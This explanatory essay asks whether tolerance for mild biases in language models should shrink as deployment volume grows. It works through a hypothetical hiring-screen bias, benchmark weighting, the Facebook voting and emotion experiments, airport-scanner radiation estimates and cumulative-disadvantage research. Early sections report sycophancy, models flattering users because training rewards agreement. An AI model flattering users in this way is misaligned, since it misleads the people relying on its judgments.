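# Should tolerance for a mild model tendency shrink as deployment volume grows?

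## The question and the quantities it depends on

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Companies use these programs to talk with people and, increasingly, to make or prepare decisions about them. A mild tendency is a systematic lean in a model's behaviour that is small in any single decision or answer. Every model makes errors in all directions, which partly cancel, but a mild tendency pushes one way more often than the other. The question is whether people should tolerate less of such a lean when the model makes more decisions.

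Suppose an employer uses a model to sort job applications, and the model passes applicants from one ethnic group slightly less often than equally qualified applicants from another. An assistant might also describe one party's tax policy in slightly warmer words than the other party's, or a chatbot might praise a user's business plan a little more than the plan deserves. Researchers call this last habit sycophancy, and Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, trace it to training, where people who rate a model's answers reward agreement more consistently than correction, so the model learns to agree. The person at the other end of any one of these exchanges would have little to complain about and would probably notice nothing.

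### People reached and decisions made

OpenAI said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in late September 2026, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). At a press briefing on 2 December, the company reported more than 1.2 billion, with over 100 million paying, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed 100 million in November 2023, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), so the number has grown twelvefold in about three years. Google's Gemini app and Meta's assistant each have around a billion monthly users, but TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* cautions against comparing monthly counts with OpenAI's weekly one.

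These are counts of people. Deployment volume is the number of decisions or answers a model produces in a period, and it can grow even if the number of users doesn't. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use the chatbot more often, and for a wider range of tasks, the longer they have it. The company has also begun to sell agents that work without a prompt. According to Mediasat, these agents watch a user's email and calendar and flag changes the user may have missed. A model can then make many small judgments a day for one person who hasn't typed anything.

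Much of the volume never passes through a chat window, because other companies' software sends text directly to OpenAI's models. When ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, OpenAI put this traffic at more than 15 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute. If a résumé and the verdict on it came to 2,000 tokens, which is a reasonable assumption, that traffic would be enough to screen 10 million job applications in 80 seconds, and user counts would not include the applicants.

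### The running example and the formula

Suppose a model screens 10 million job applications, 5 million from each of two groups, A and B, whose qualifications are the same on average. The model passes 50% of group A and 49.5% of group B, or 2,500,000 people from A and 2,475,000 from B, a shortfall of 25,000 people. These numbers are invented, and chosen so that the gap looks negligible as a percentage and large as a headcount. All the later arguments can start from them.

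The per-decision effect is the average change in outcome that the tendency causes in one decision. For an applicant from group B, the tendency lowers the chance of passing by half a percentage point. About one in a hundred of group B's 2,525,000 rejections would not have happened at group A's pass rate, but nobody can tell which ones, even by reading the individual files.

The per-decision effect is an average, so it can hide large differences between cases and describe none of them well. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) reports a test in which eleven models assigned priority levels, on a five-step scale, to pairs of emergency scenarios that differed in a demographic detail. Across 19,800 classifications, six of the fifteen pairs showed almost no difference in any model, in either of two languages. The other nine accounted for all the measured bias,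 including every gap larger than half a step, and the bias was concentrated in scenarios without clear signs of threat.

The size of the effect also depends on which outcome is measured. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) compares how models treat different personae. One of its experiments showed only a few significant differences, with no pattern. In another, on the salaries that models advised people to ask for, the differences tended to compound when the traits that drew the highest and the lowest advice were combined. Salary advice differs from résumé screening, but in both, a test that shows no effect may have used an outcome in which the tendency hardly appears.

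Severity is how bad the outcome is for the person who suffers it. One applicant rejected at the first screen might lose an afternoon, while another might lose the only suitable job in town. In police dispatch, a wrong priority level could lead to a death. Severity can change while the lean and the volume stay the same. Under the heading "Capability Outgrows Tolerance", Kazeev and Phan argue that a chatbot that agrees with a bad business plan is an annoyance, while an agent that agrees with the plan and then helps carry it out can ruin someone. Their argument concerns what models can do, and it would hold for a model with a single user.

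The three quantities combine into the expected aggregate harm:

expected aggregate harm = deployment volume × probability of harm per decision × severity

or, in symbols, H = N × p × s. In the running example N is the 5 million applications from group B, p is 0.005, and s is one lost interview, which gives 25,000 lost interviews. One can equally take all 10 million applications, but then p is the average over both groups, 0.0025, and the answer is the same. Combining the 10 million with the 0.005 would double the harm by mistake.

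The figure of 25,000 assumes that an unbiased model would pass everybody at group A's rate of 50%. If employers had a fixed number of interviews to give, an unbiased model would pass 49.75% of each group, and the correction would move 12,500 places from A to B. In screening, the per-decision effect equals p, the probability of harm, because the outcome is pass or fail and the lean acts directly on it. With flattery the two differ, because slightly too much praise may do nothing to most users and lead a few into a bad investment. A 1% lean towards flattery therefore does not mean that 1% of users come to harm, and somebody has to estimate p separately.

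The formula leaves out the correlation between harms. Harms are correlated when they fall on the same people or in the same direction because many decisions share one model. Correlation does not change the expected total, since the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values whether or not the parts move together. It does change who bears the total and how far the actual result may stray from the expected one. If a thousand employers each had their own prejudices, an applicant whom one of them undervalued might do better with the next. If all thousand relied on one model, she would face the same bias from every employer.

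Changing suppliers may not help her much either. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) compares the adjectives that ten models, from developers in several parts of the world, associate with speakers of different dialects. For African American Vernacular English, nine of the ten showed raised negative associations when the speaker was a prospective neighbour, and all ten did when the speaker was a prospective roommate. The paper attributes the pattern to the web text that such models have in common, which is plausible but inferred from the similarity of the results.

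### Judging the total or judging each interaction

People who accept every number in the running example can still disagree about what to do with them. One view, which Kazeev and Phan take in a June 2026 paper, is that the 25,000 is what counts. The paper mainly argues that developers should hold models to accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness and stop training them towards whatever users prefer. An appendix adds that developers deploy frontier models billions of times a day, in fields including hiring, education and health care, and that small nudges away from accuracy or honesty "compound across the population". Kazeev and Phan write that a 1% bias towards telling people what they want to hear amounts, at population scale, to "a measurable reduction in the supply of accurate information".

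They do not measure the reduction, but the case for judging the total does not rest on their example. Whoever decides to deploy the screening model makes one choice with 10 million consequences, and it seems natural to judge a choice by all its foreseeable effects. If an official crossed 25,000 names off a list by hand, nobody would excuse him because crossing off each name was a small act.

"Compound" can mean that small harms add up, as they do in H = N × p × s, or that they feed on one another, so that the total exceeds the sum. Kazeev and Phan do mention feedback loops, and some evidence for the stronger meaning comes from simulation. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) describes experiments in which networks of model agents exchanged messages about a claim, and the experimenters changed only the framing of the messages. Effects too small to detect in a single exchange grew over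 thirty rounds into large shifts in the group's average belief. Those experiments involved only models, however, and when people receive the messages the total may also fall short of the sum. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports that nudges often have much weaker effects in large field deployments than in academic studies, and that they can fade with repetition. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that evaluators should investigate whether harms build up through repeated use without presuming that they do, which is probably the sensible position.

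The opposing view, the per-interaction standard, is that one should judge each decision or answer by itself, however many there are. Much of current safety testing works this way. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) says the guiding question of this testing is whether a model ever emits dangerous content, and *Affective AI Safety* (2026) says existing safety frameworks focus mainly on harms to individuals. Both descriptions are criticisms, but there are real arguments for the standard.

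An applicant from group B loses half a percentage point of her chance of an interview whether the model screens a hundred other people or 10 million. If the treatment is fair to her in the small case, it is hard to see how screening more people makes it unfair. The model's benefits also grow with every decision it makes. Under a limit on the total number of lost interviews, ten vendors who each screened a million applications with identical copies of the model could all comply, while one vendor who screened all 10 million would not, although the same 25,000 people would go without interviews. The per-interaction standard treats all eleven vendors alike, and a reviewer can apply it before release without forecasting how popular the product will become.

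Under this standard, the verdict does not depend on N. The standard can still be strict enough to condemn a half-point gap between equally qualified groups in an office that handled two hundred applications, where the expected shortfall is half a person. A reviewer may still need a large N to detect the lean, because no single file reveals it. Only after examining a very large number of decisions and finding that the lean exists can the reviewer ask whether it is acceptable for one applicant to face it. Either view allows the use of large samples for measurement.

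Nobody has to use one standard for everything. Kazeev and Phan treat honesty as a constraint that no good outcome can override, so a model must not assert what it represents as false, even when the lie would help the user. That rule applies to each interaction, but they also appeal to population totals in the same paper. Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models also mixes the two standards. In the text that *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces, the number of people affected is one factor in the weight of a potential harm, and the model is to set that weight against the benefits of acting.

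### Releasing a model and repairing it

"Acceptable" can refer to two decisions. Release tolerance is the largest tendency a model can have and be acceptable to deploy. Repair tolerance is the largest tendency that may be left uncorrected in a deployed model. An employer could reasonably hold that the screening model is good enough to use but that it would be wrong to leave the half-point gap uncorrected.

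Volume bears on repair in a fairly direct way. Suppose that a correction costs a fixed sum C, for engineering and testing, however many applications the model then handles. If one judges by totals, the correction is worth making when the harm it prevents exceeds its cost:

N × p × s > C, or equivalently p > C / (N × s)

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the repair tolerance, and it shrinks in proportion as N grows. If the correction costs $1 million and restores 25,000 lost interviews, each one costs $40, which few people would call too much. For an employer with 10,000 applications, half of them from group B, the same gap loses group B 25 interviews, and the same correction costs $40,000 for each. A lean that was not worth fixing when a product was small can become worth fixing as the product grows, as ChatGPT has, even if the model doesn't change.

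Deciding whether to release the model requires a different comparison, between using the model and whatever would happen without it. If the benefits and harms both grow in proportion to the number of decisions, N, then N cancels out, and the release tolerance is the same for ten thousand applications as for ten million. Whether both do grow proportionally is disputed.

The result for repair assumes that the cost is fixed. Some corrections also make every answer slightly worse, such as when a developer cures flattery by making an assistant curt, or reduces slant by having it decline more questions. If c is the loss per answer, the total cost of the repair is C + cN, and the repair tolerance becomes (C/N + c) / s. As volume grows, this falls towards c/s but never below it. At very large volumes, the fixed cost of the engineering hardly matters, and the loss of usefulness per answer limits the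 repair.

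## From a small effect per decision to a number of people harmed

The running example starts with pass rates, but a model often gives only scores, and an employer decides how to use them. Estimating how many people a gap in scores harms then requires knowing the employer's cutoff score, how many decisions the gap changes at that cutoff, how many people those decisions affect, and what each person loses.

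### From scores to decisions

Suppose the screening model scores every application from 0 to 100, and the scores in each group form a bell curve with about two-thirds of them within 10 points of the average. Group A averages 60 and group B averages 59.875, an eighth of a point less. If the employer passes everyone who scores 60 or more, 50% of group A and 49.5% of group B get through, which is the half-point gap of the running example. For a small score gap, a simple product gives the gap in pass rates:

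gap in pass rates ≈ score gap × share of applicants per point of score at the cut-off

Near the middle of the curve, each point of score holds about 4% of the applicants, and an eighth of 4% is 0.5%.

Now suppose the model and the score gap stay the same, but the employer can interview far fewer people and raises the cut-off to 80.5, which only 2% of group A reach. Near that cut-off, each one-point range of scores contains about 0.5% of the applicants, so the gap in pass rates falls to 0.06 percentage points. Group A gets 100,000 interviews and group B gets 97,000. The shortfall drops from 25,000 to 3,000, but a group B applicant's chance of an interview is now 3% lower than a group A applicant's, compared with 1% lower before.

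Real scores don't always follow a smooth curve, and when they don't, the gap between group averages may not indicate how many people from each group are selected. If four applicants from group A score 70, 80, 90 and 100, and four from group B all score 85, both groups average 85. An employer who fills two places by highest score gives both to group A, but one who fills six gives four to group B.

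*Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) tested how much this matters on ten open-weight language models, using two tasks. In the first task, a model read a job description and a résumé and judged whether the candidate was a good fit. The probability of a "yes" was the candidate's score. Each pool held eight candidates, one from each combination of two sexes and four ethnic groups, and only the names signalled the group. The researchers filled between one and five places with the highest-scoring candidates and repeated the selection over 1,800 rounds. In the second task, the models graded English essays by native speakers and by learners from ten Asian countries and territories.

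The researchers then compared the gaps in selection with measures of bias that an auditor could compute from the scores alone. In résumé screening with one place to fill, the correlation between the average score gap and the gap in selection rates was 0.13, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is none. It stayed below 0.2 however many places they filled. Two measures of the distance between the groups' score distributions predicted the selection gap no better. On the essays, the same three measures had correlations between 0.79 and 0.89, perhaps because the grades were more evenly spread, while the résumé scores bunched at the high end with some extreme outliers. A buyer who used these measures to choose a fair résumé screener would often have ranked a more biased model ahead of a less biased one.

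One measure, the rank-biserial correlation, did predict selection well, with correlations of 0.86 for résumés and 0.94 for essays. It is calculated by pairing every candidate from one group with every candidate from the other, then subtracting the share of pairs the second group wins from the share the first group wins. Its success is not very surprising, since the simulated employers also chose by rank. It can still fail. In the example with eight applicants, each group wins half of the sixteen pairs, so the measure is zero even though group A takes both places. A safer method is to apply the employer's actual cut-off to the scores and count who gets through. Cyberey and colleagues simulated the selections and had GPT-3.5 write the résumés, so the gaps they found may not carry over to real hiring. But their warning against inferring outcomes from average scores does not depend on the size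 of those gaps.

### From decisions to people

Given the pass rates, most of the remaining calculation is multiplication. The table applies the same gap to the 10 million applications and to one employer with 1,000 applicants from each group.

| Step | 5 million applicants per group | 1,000 applicants per group |
|---|---|---|
| Average scores, A and B | 60 and 59.875 | 60 and 59.875 |
| Pass rates, A and B | 50% and 49.5% | 50% and 49.5% |
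| Applicants passed, A and B | 2,500,000 and 2,475,000 | 500 and 495 |
| Interviews lost | 25,000 | 5 |
| Jobs lost, if one interview in ten leads to a job | 2,500 | 0.5 |

The figure in the last row is probably too high, because a slight lean changes the result only for applicants close to the cut-off, and they would have been among the weakest candidates at interview.

For the small employer, the figure of 5 is an average over many rounds of hiring. Chance variation in who applies typically moves the difference between the groups by about 22 people, so group B would do at least as well as group A in roughly four rounds out of ten. A significance test on one such employer's records would therefore seldom detect the lean.

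The 25,000 is also a net figure, so more decisions than that may have changed. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 500 pairings of a job with a résumé, varying only a short phrase about the candidate's sex and ethnicity. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its verdict least often, in 9.1% of cases, while a small Llama model did so in 37%. Such changes go in both directions and may largely cancel out. If the screening model wrongly rejected 75,000 people from group B and wrongly passed another 50,000, the net shortfall would still be 25,000, but 75,000 people would have lost an interview because of their group.

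Some people also send more than one application. If everyone in group B sent ten, the 5 million applications would come from 500,000 people, and the 25,000 lost interviews could be spread over between 2,500 and 25,000 of them.

### Weighing severity

To compare a lost interview with a missed diagnosis or a slanted news summary, somebody has to assign each a weight. Mekky and colleagues do so in a benchmark published in October 2025, which combines twelve datasets into one score for each of their eight models. They sort nine uses of language models into three tiers, according to how reversible the harm is, how vulnerable the people are and how quickly the harm arrives. Medicine, legal judgment, recruitment and mental health count as severe and get a weight of 3. Education, recommendations and translation get 2, and news summaries and general chatbots get 1. A model receives a fairness score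 f between 0 and 1 on each dataset, higher being fairer, and the total is a weighted average:

HALF score = 100 × Σ(w × f) / Σw

The choice of weights can decide which of two models looks fairer. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model that works through intermediate steps before answering, did better than GPT-4.1-mini on the severe uses combined but worse on the other two tiers. The last row of the table below shows the published scores, and the other two rows are calculated from the twelve dataset scores.

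| Weights (severe : moderate : mild) | o4-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 55.5 | 56.6 |
| 2 : 2 : 1 | 57.0 | 57.7 |
| 3 : 2 : 1 | 58.5 | 57.9 |

GPT-4.1-mini leads under equal weights and still leads when severe harms count twice as much as mild ones. When severe harms count three times as much, o4-mini overtakes it. Mekky and colleagues claim larger reorderings, but their column of unweighted scores doesn't match the plain averages of the twelve datasets. For Claude 4 Sonnet, they list 76.3, but the average is 60.9. They acknowledge that the weights are value judgments and that hospitals, schools or regulators might reasonably choose others.

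A low score doesn't always mean that a model disadvantages a group, either. One of the medical datasets measures how far a misleading cue in the question lowers accuracy, whoever the patient is. On one of the mental health datasets, a Llama model scored badly largely because it refused more than 6,200 prompts, and the refusals affected prompts about minors most.

For judging a tendency at high volume, the more serious limit is that the weights represent only severity. A general chatbot gets a weight of 1 whether a thousand people use it or a billion. In the formula H = N × p × s, the benchmark supplies a rough s and a measure of bias that might help to estimate p, but the user has to add N. The ratio between the weights can then determine which tendency does more total harm. Suppose a flattering chatbot leaves 1 million people slightly misinformed, while the screening model causes 25,000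 people to lose an interview. If a lost interview counts three times as much as a flattering answer, the chatbot does more harm, at 1,000,000 against 75,000. If it counts a hundred times as much, the screening model does more, at 2,500,000 against 1,000,000. The order changes at a ratio of 40 to 1, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the true ratio is above or below that.

### Two experiments at Facebook

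In two experiments, researchers measured a tiny effect on a very large population and argued that the total effect mattered. Neither experiment involved a language model, but both show how much judgment goes into multiplying a small effect by the number of people exposed to it.

The first took place on 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, randomly divided the adult American users who opened Facebook that day into three groups. About 60 million saw a reminder to vote, with a button to report having voted and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. About 611,000 saw the reminder without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher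 among those who saw the pictures of friends than among those who saw no message, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 0.17 points. The reminder without pictures had no measurable effect on turnout.

From this, Bond and colleagues estimated that the message brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through their close friends. They pointed out that George Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

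The estimate of 60,000 is lower than 0.39% of 60 million, which is 234,000, because it uses a more cautious N. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) describes this choice when it reuses the method. It multiplies the effect by the number of treated users matched to a voting record, then divides by 0.40 because the available records covered about 40% of registered voters. This assumes that the message had no effect on the many users who couldn't be matched, for instance because of a nickname or a typing error. If it affected them as much as the others, the direct total would be nearly four times as large.

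The 280,000 figure is less certain because it depends on who counts as a close friend. Bond and colleagues say they drew that line arbitrarily, at the top fifth of friendships by frequency of interaction. The comparison with Florida also assumes that the extra votes would favour one side, which the experiment did not test. The reminder was neutral, so even 340,000 extra votes might have changed nothing. Harm in elections doesn't rise in proportion to exposure, since a few hundred votes can decide one race and make no difference in most. Some objections were unrelated to the numbers, including that users took part "unwittingly", as National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook* put it.

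*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the second experiment, in which consent became the main issue. For one week in January 2012, the researchers changed what 689,003 users saw in their news feeds. Some saw fewer posts with positive words and others fewer with negative words, while comparison groups lost a similar share of posts at random. Software then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts. When people saw fewer positive posts, positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points as a share of what they wrote, and negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06 points. Those who posted wrote around 200 words each that week, so the largest effect was roughly one fewer positive word for every five people.

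Kramer and his two co-authors conceded that the effects were small, but argued that even the smallest would have meant "hundreds of thousands of emotion expressions in status updates per day" across Facebook in early 2013. Pew Research Center summed up the findings as "not much, actually". PsyPost's *Facebook emotions can be viral but aren’t very contagious* objected that word-counting software will take "I would love you to be quiet" for a happy remark. The large total is a count of words, and nobody measured how much worse off people were when they wrote an extra gloomy word. The researchers appealed to the known connection between emotions and physical health, but their experiment did not measure health, so it provides N and an effect on language but no value for s.

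The journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out, although as a private company it did not have to follow the federal rules on research. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* reports that a group of ethicists responded to critical press coverage by saying it overplayed the danger. It is hard to defend the experiment by arguing both that the effects were too small to need anyone's consent and that their total was important for public health, because the first claim takes much of the force out of the argument from scale and the second strengthens the case for asking first.

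### The uncertainty of the total

The per-decision effect is an estimate, even if everyone agrees on N and on severity. Jones and colleagues repeated the voting experiment during the 2012 presidential election and found a direct effect of 0.24 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 such studies, ran from 0.03 to 0.44. Their central estimate was 90,000 extra voters, and the ends of the interval correspond to 11,000 and 160,000. That result also relies on an adjustment for whether people had voted in 2010. Without it, the interval includes zero, running from 18,000 votes lost to 145,000 gained. The comparison group limited the precision because it had only 150,000 people, while the treated group had more than 14 million.

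An auditor of the screening model would face the same difficulty. Suppose she tests it on 100,000 applications from each group and finds the half-point gap. Her 95% interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.94 percentage points, or about 3,000 to 47,000 lost interviews over 5 million applications from group B. To halve the width of the interval, she would need four times as many test applications.

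She can narrow the range by submitting each résumé twice and changing only the name, which removes the differences between applicants. If the model changed its decision on 10% of the pairs, close to the rates that Mekky and colleagues found for the steadier models, 100,000 pairs would narrow the range to between 15,000 and 35,000. But this test measures only the effect of the name. If the model also marks people down for a dialect or a school that is more common in group B, the real total could lie outside that range.

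## When harm is not proportional to exposure

The formula H = N × p × s gives every decision the same probability of harm, so doubling the decisions doubles the harm. That is a safe assumption when each decision concerns a different person and nobody's outcome depends on anyone else's. In the running example, the five-millionth applicant from group B faces the same half-point disadvantage as the first. The assumption is less safe when the same people encounter a tendency repeatedly, or when someone infers the harm from a weak tendency by measuring the harm from a strong one. The total harm then depends on the dose-response curve, a term from toxicology for how the harm to a person changes with the amount they receive.

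### What repetition does to the total

Suppose an assistant gives a billion slightly flattering answers, either 1,000 each to 1 million people or 10 each to 100 million. The table shows the harm, in arbitrary units, under four assumptions about how repetition affects it.

| Effect on one person | 1 million people, 1,000 answers each | 100 million people, 10 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional: every answer does 1 unit of harm | 1 billion | 1 billion |
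| Threshold: the first 100 answers do nothing, later ones 1 unit each | 900 million | 0 |
| Fading: the first answer does 1 unit, and each later one half as much as the one before | 2 million | 200 million |
| Build-up: the first answer does 1 unit, the second 2, the third 3, and so on | 500 billion | 5.5 billion |

In each case here, deployment volume is a billion answers. If effects fade with repeated exposure, total harm depends almost entirely on how many people are reached, and heavy users who double their use add hardly any harm. If effects build up, the same doubling roughly quadruples the harm. If there is a threshold, only heavy users are at risk. Since people use ChatGPT more often the longer they have it, the tolerance for a mild tendency could depend on which of these is true even if the number of users stopped growing. Effects can also cancel, for instance when a user notices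 that an assistant praises everything and starts to discount the praise.

Individual thresholds don't create a threshold for the whole population. In the screening example, losing an eighth of a point doesn't change the result for most applicants, but those who would otherwise have just reached the cut-off now miss it. With 5 million applicants scattered on both sides of the cut-off, the number of lost interviews is still proportional to the score gap, as long as the gap is small. The total falls to zero only if practically everyone is too far from their threshold for the lean to move them across it.

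### A billion airport scans

Around 2011, American airports were installing backscatter scanners, which use weak X-rays to look under passengers' clothing. David Brenner, a radiation researcher at Columbia University, put the risk of cancer from one scan at one in 10 million, according to PBS's *For Frequent Fliers, How Big a Concern Is Backscatter Body Scan Radiation*. He told PBS that individual travellers need not worry, but that a billion people passing through the machines would be "a whole different ball game". According to the Cancer Prevention and Treatment Fund's *Airport Security and Radiation*, he multiplied the risk of one scan by the number of scans in a year. By that method, a billion scans would cause 100 cancers.

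Mehta and Smith-Bindman multiplied in the same way and got a much smaller number. According to AuntMinnie's *Study finds no significant risk from airport x-ray scanners*, they assumed 100 million passengers would take 750 million flights in a year, with a dose of 0.1 microsieverts per scan. They estimated that six of those passengers would eventually develop cancer because of the scans, while 40 million would develop it anyway. That is one cancer per 125 million scans, so Brenner's estimate of the risk per scan is more than twelve times as high.

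Counting cancers could not settle the matter, because chance alone would typically move a total of 40 million by about 5,000, enough to hide either estimate. Researchers have to infer the risk of a scan from people who received far larger doses, and the result depends on how they assume risk changes with dose. If risk is proportional to dose even at very low doses, the estimates hold. If the body fully repairs damage at those doses, the true number could be zero. Passengers also already receive natural background radiation, which Diagnostic Imaging puts at about 3 millisieverts a year, or 30,000 scans' worth, so the question is whether a little more adds any risk.

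Radiation specialists call the sum of everyone's doses the collective dose. A billion scans at 0.1 microsieverts each add up to 100 person-sieverts, the same as 100 people each receiving one sievert, which is enough to make a person ill. *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (ICRP) warned against calculating deaths from trivial doses to large populations. ICRPaedia, the commission's reference site, still describes collective dose as a valuable tool for deciding how best to protect workers and the public. Before ICRP revised its rules, some members of a committee at the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency had similarly called it "somewhat problematic" to add very small doses over huge populations and long periods. Trivial doses may still be harmful. The objection is that multiplying by a billion makes an unverified assumption about how harm varies with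 dose look like a count of deaths.

David Schauer, then executive director of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (Live Science, *Airport X-Ray Cancer Risks Low, But Population Risks Exist, Expert Says*), had a different objection. According to Diagnostic Imaging, he argued that turning a tiny individual risk into a public health concern distorts it, especially beside the risks people accept every day. A six-hour flight exposes a passenger to about 14 microsieverts, more than a hundred times as much as the scan. If six cancers are attributed to the scanners, the same arithmetic gives several hundred for the flights.

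That comparison shows that the scanners are a small part of the risk of flying, but it doesn't show that the six cancers are unreal or acceptable. Much of Brenner's case rests on his point that millimetre-wave scanners could do the same job without ionising radiation. If they worked equally well and cost no more, even a small chance of preventing a cancer would be reason enough to switch, whatever the total number of cancers. The total matters if they cost more. Suppose they cost an extra $10 million a year for a billion scans. Each cancer prevented would then cost $100,000 at Brenner's risk per scan, or $1.25 million at Mehta and Smith-Bindman's. If the dose were below a threshold for harm, switching would prevent no cancers.

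ICRP's warning is a weak objection to the figure of 25,000 lost interviews, because an auditor can measure the half-point gap directly, by running a large enough sample of applications through the model, instead of inferring it from a larger gap. Flattery is closer to the radiation case. If researchers found that an extremely sycophantic chatbot ruined one user in a thousand, they could not conclude that a chatbot a hundredth as sycophantic would ruin one in a hundred thousand.

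### Small disadvantages over several stages

Build-up can occur without any change in the tendency itself. Suppose the employer's hiring process has five stages, and each passes 50% of the group A candidates who reach it and 49.5% of those from group B. The ratio between the pass rates is 0.99 at every stage, and over all five it is

0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951

Out of 5 million applicants in each group, 156,250 from group A and about 148,600 from group B pass every stage. Group B's relative disadvantage grows from 1% after the first stage to 4.9% after the last, but its shortfall in people drops from 25,000 to about 7,700 because so few candidates from either group remain. Whether the harm has grown depends on how much worse it is to lose a job than to lose a first interview.

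The calculation also assumes that the lean has a new effect at each stage. If the same model rescored the same résumés against the same cut-off, everyone who passed the first time would pass again, so group B would lose no one else.

Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015), in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test*, use a similar formula for people who face a bias repeatedly. If a member of the majority avoids a bad outcome with probability p₁ on each occasion, and a member of a disadvantaged group with probability p₂, the gap after k occasions is

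gap = p₁ᵏ − p₂ᵏ

If two groups have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98 of avoiding a bad outcome on each occasion, the gap between their chances of avoiding it every time is 4.7 percentage points after five occasions and 17.4 after twenty-five. The formula suits cases where one bad outcome does lasting damage, as a school suspension might. Greenwald and his co-authors also list repeated job applications among the settings where small effects accumulate, but the formula is misleading there because a job seeker needs only one success. If applicants from the running example each apply to five employers who decide independently, 96.9% of group A and 96.7% of group B get at least one interview, so the gap shrinks from half a point to less than a fifth of a point. That result depends on the employers' decisions being independent, which they are not when the employers share one model.

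### Simulated promotions

In 1996 Martell, Lane and Emrich published a computer simulation of the same process inside a company with several levels. Men received slightly higher performance ratings than women on average, and repeated rounds of promotion turned this small difference into a large male advantage at the top. The simulation is still widely cited as evidence that small biases matter.

Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, rebuilt the model to find out what the result depended on. The male advantage took decades of ordinary promotion cycles to develop. It also required a constant gap in average ratings, an equal spread of ratings within each sex, and employees who left at random and at a low, steady rate. The cumulative effect shrank when Meldgin and colleagues raised the rate of departures, and also when departures depended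 more on how well or badly people performed.

Their extended version showed that differences in the spread of ratings can often matter more than differences in the averages. Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich (2007) had similarly found, in *Simulating Gender Stratification*, that giving men a bonus in their evaluations produced the strongest effect, but widening the spread of men's scores produced similar stratification. Spread matters because high cut-offs select from the edge of the distribution. Suppose groups A and B both average 60, with a typical spread of 10 points in A and 9.5 in B. A cut-off of 60 passes half of each group, while a cut-off of 80.5 passes 2% of A and about 1.5% of B.

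In another simulation, the bias itself grows. Emory University's *This Is How Everyday Sexism Could Stop You From Getting That Promotion* (2021) describes ten years of promotions at an invented company, NormCorp, which undervalues women's performance by 3%. Some women complain and are penalized for seeming self-promoting, and as the share of women falls, those who remain face more stereotyping. Each of these biases is based on research, but the designers wrote the feedback into the simulation's rules, so the simulation can show where such feedback would lead but not how strong it is in real companies.

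A screening model fits some of these assumptions better than a group of managers does. Its lean probably stays the same from one round to the next, at least until the developer updates it. But the original result requires decades, and few employers will keep one model that long, so the lean would have to persist through many updates.

### The dispute over small effects in psychology

Psychologists have long argued about whether effects that look negligible in a laboratory matter in everyday life. One dispute concerns the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which uses differences in how quickly people sort words and faces into categories as signs of a preference. IAT scores predict discriminatory behaviour only weakly. A 2009 review by Greenwald and others found an average correlation of 0.236 for tests about black and white people, and a 2013 review by Oswald and others found 0.148.

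Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek argued that even the lower figure was large enough to matter to society. They applied it to police stops in New York, where a 1999 report had found that officers stopped, on average, 38% more of a precinct's black population than of its white population. They calculated that the gap between black and white stops would be 9,976 a year smaller if every officer scored one standard deviation below average on the IAT than if every officer scored one standard deviation above. That difference equals 5.7% of all stops.

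In their reply, *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, Oswald and his co-authors objected that such thought experiments depend on "untested and arguably untenable assumptions". The police example does require a lot of assumptions: that variation between 76 precincts can stand in for variation between officers, that a correlation found mostly in laboratories holds on the street, and that officers with lower scores would behave differently because of those scores. Kang (2024), in *Little Things Matter a Lot*, accepts that the test predicts discrimination only weakly, but argues that small burdens can accumulate into a large impact on someone's life.

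The formula for repeated disadvantage is correct if its probabilities are, but the reply casts doubt on deriving real probabilities from a laboratory test. Greenwald and colleagues give a firmer example, a trial of aspirin among male doctors in which the share who had a heart attack fell from 2.16% to 1.27%. The correlation was only 0.035, but the trial measured heart attacks themselves. An audit that counts a model's actual rejections resembles the aspirin trial, while a political questionnaire given to a model to predict what its users will believe is more like the IAT.

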